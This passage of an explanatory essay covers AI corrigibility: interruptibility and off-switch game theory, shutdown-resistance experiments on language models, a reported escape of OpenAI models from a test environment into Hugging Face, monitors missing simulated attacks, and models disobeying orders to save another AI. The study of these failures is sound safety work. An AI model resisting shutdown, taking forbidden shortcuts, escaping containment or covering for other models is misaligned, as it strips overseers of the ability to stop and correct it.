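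They also argue against relying on restraints like those Fang proposes, at least for machines smarter than people. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design would burn the bread. They would rather not build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a very capable machine might find a gap that its makers missed. Built-in rules have a similar weakness. If the programmers penalise deception, a machine that still gains from misleading them has a reason to look for methods that their definition of deception leaves out.

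Corrigibility at least doesn't require an AI to have a full set of human values. Nayebi (2026) calls it a more "universally neutral" target, since people who disagree about ethics may still agree that they should be able to correct a machine.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

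Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, and to keep it from affecting what the robot learns about the task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action as follows, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

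Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa learns from the forced action and lowers the estimated value of whatever led to it. Q-learning instead uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption leaves no lasting bias, provided the robot still explores enough. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers mostly use for reinforcement learning in language models, are not safely interruptible unless someone modifies them, which is only sometimes possible.

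Orseau and Armstrong's research concerns what a robot learns when people use its off switch. The robot in the example already has that switch, although some press coverage, including Myers's *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, described the work itself as a kill switch. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the robot the correct reward. A robot with a harmful goal could be safely interruptible and still resume pursuing that goal as soon as the interruption ended.

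### A machine with a reason to wait

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine that would actively prefer to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person veto it.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and vetoes only the bad plan, the averages are:

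Acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Waiting for a possible veto = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting, because the veto prevents the bad outcome. It has no reason to disable the switch, since it would learn from a press that the plan was bad.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure its plan is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or waits. If it thinks the person might veto the plan by mistake, it prefers to act. Human error also reduces the advantage when the robot is unsure. The table lists two robots and the value of waiting for each, assuming the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans.

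| | Robot 80% sure the plan is good | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, person never wrong | 8 | 9.9 |
| Waiting, person wrong 1 time in 10 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Waiting, person wrong 1 time in 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Waiting, person wrong half the time | 2 | 4.9 |
| Acting at once | 4 | 9.7 |

The less confident robot should wait as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time, and the more confident one only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

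The 99% is the robot's own estimate, so if faulty training has made it wrongly confident, it will ignore the person in just the cases where a veto would help. The robot also has to be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already imagined a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

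### Do language models stop when people tell them to?

Language models have no explicit table of payoffs, so researchers have to test them. Failure rates in the stop-command tests by Tong and colleagues ranged from 2% to 100%. Other experiments help explain this wide variation.

In one of the best-known shutdown tests, from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar test 1,000 times for each set of instructions. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it went straight ahead and triggered the shutdown. It did so in 7% of runs without advance instructions about shutdown, and in 84% when they had told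 it beforehand to allow one. Compliance reached 100% when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths, even if they also told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

Google DeepMind concluded that the model was mostly confused about which instruction took priority, though the team did not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on the team's post disagreed, arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. The commenter said this is the reasoning people worry about, and that a clear order had merely outweighed it this time. A co-author replied that reasoning about a single task is weak evidence of a general drive to survive.

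The experiment fits both accounts. If confusion is the whole problem, developers can fix it by ranking the instructions, but if models resist whenever stopping conflicts with a goal, developers would have to anticipate every such conflict. Palisade's clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The model acted to prevent a shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not end it.

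Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce the ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. Some shortcuts involved interfering with a planned shutdown, and others involved actions such as taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A conflict between following the rules and finishing the task seems to matter more than high stakes, though the researchers do not claim to know the models' motives.

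Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test. They inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models, which could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real developers. The team also ran smaller tests without the signature check, including some in which a false stop request appeared in the data the model was reading. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

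| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

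Without the check, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop but obeyed only one false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly the reverse. A low refusal rate is not always good, because a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. In the command-line tasks, the most common reason models gave for continuing was suspicion of the request. Suspicion does not explain every failure, since about 61% of those in the sessions with real developers came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' responses gave finishing the work first as the reason.

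In the tests reported in the table, the researchers did not execute the models' commands, so the percentages measure how models respond, not how much damage they would do.

### The escape into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* ("AI safety risks become prominent"; 招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that the company was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable, unreleased model.

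OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the model. Containment that is strong enough for one model may be too weak for its successor, so engineers have to test it against the most capable system they plan to put inside. The environment also lacked a good alarm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

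OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This helps with the hesitant nurse, because the system stops unless someone finds a reason to let it continue. But it only works if the monitor notices the problem. Axios reports that in a test of Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

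AI monitors may also be unreliable if models protect one another. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes experiments by researchers in California in which leading models disobeyed instructions to save another AI from shutdown. A company that relies on one model to stop another should therefore keep a way for a person to stop it directly.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped on request in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. OpenAI may have run it differently in its own evaluation, but the two results are consistent, because a model that obeys every order to stop can still cross a boundary before anyone gives the order. The fence would therefore still be needed even if every model were corrigible.

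### The case for limits from outside

One strong reply to the alignment researchers is that Fang's external limits do not depend on solving alignment, and the problem that Soares and colleagues posed in 2015 still has no accepted solution. Engineers fit relief valves to imperfect boilers, and the valve opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. A hospital that buys a robot usually cannot inspect or retrain its software, but it can cap the robot's speed and lock the medicine drawer.

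The comparison with boilers is limited because a capable AI, unlike steam, might look for a way around the valve. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Bengio said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AI will almost certainly be "smart enough to go through our defenses". ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) also reports his three conditions for serious risk: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system act. A fence addresses only the surroundings. Bengio added that an AI might get past its restrictions by persuading a person to help, which a stronger barrier would not prevent.

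Some limits are harder to get around because they control something every AI needs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. A robot that moves only while it keeps receiving permission works on the same principle. But the think tank says existing versions of this mechanism need to be hardened against attack, and countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

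### What the Singapore Consensus combines

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from a meeting that May, covers both approaches. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from Tsinghua University and several American AI companies. Fang is not listed as a contributor. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper on the off-switch game, was on the steering committee.

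A companion report on AI agents gives practical advice close to Fang's approach. Operators should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point and reverse what it has done, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning, much as the hospital's engineers would put the speed limit in a separate controller. The report notes that version 2.0 of China's governance framework already called for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems.

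The report is more specific about shutdown than Fang's 2026 paper with Jia and others. It recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it or shutting it down. It also recommends that the organisation deploying the agent decide in advance what would trigger each response, and that whoever controls the computers the agent runs on be responsible for undoing its effects.

The companion report deals with agents that malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. It leaves out agents that work exactly as built but are effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The main report addresses that problem and calls for research on alignment and on controlling systems that may try to undermine human oversight. This division is sensible because companies can install a separate off switch now, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine has the right goals.

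Some Chinese researchers also want both outside rules and models with moral judgement of their own. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, as 招 and colleagues report, Yi Zeng said that scattered defences cannot cover every risk. He wants rules to be combined with an inner design, including empathy and the ability to see another's point of view, through which models develop moral judgement. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from control theory. They argue that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the people in charge.

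The signature check shows how the two approaches can work together. For Fable 5, which was suspicious of strangers but willing to obey its operator, adding this external check cut failures on the command-line tasks from 23% to zero. The check would not stop a model that was determined to carry on. A fully corrigible AI would also help maintain external controls by telling its operators when one had failed, so that they could repair it before a less cooperative system exploited the failure.
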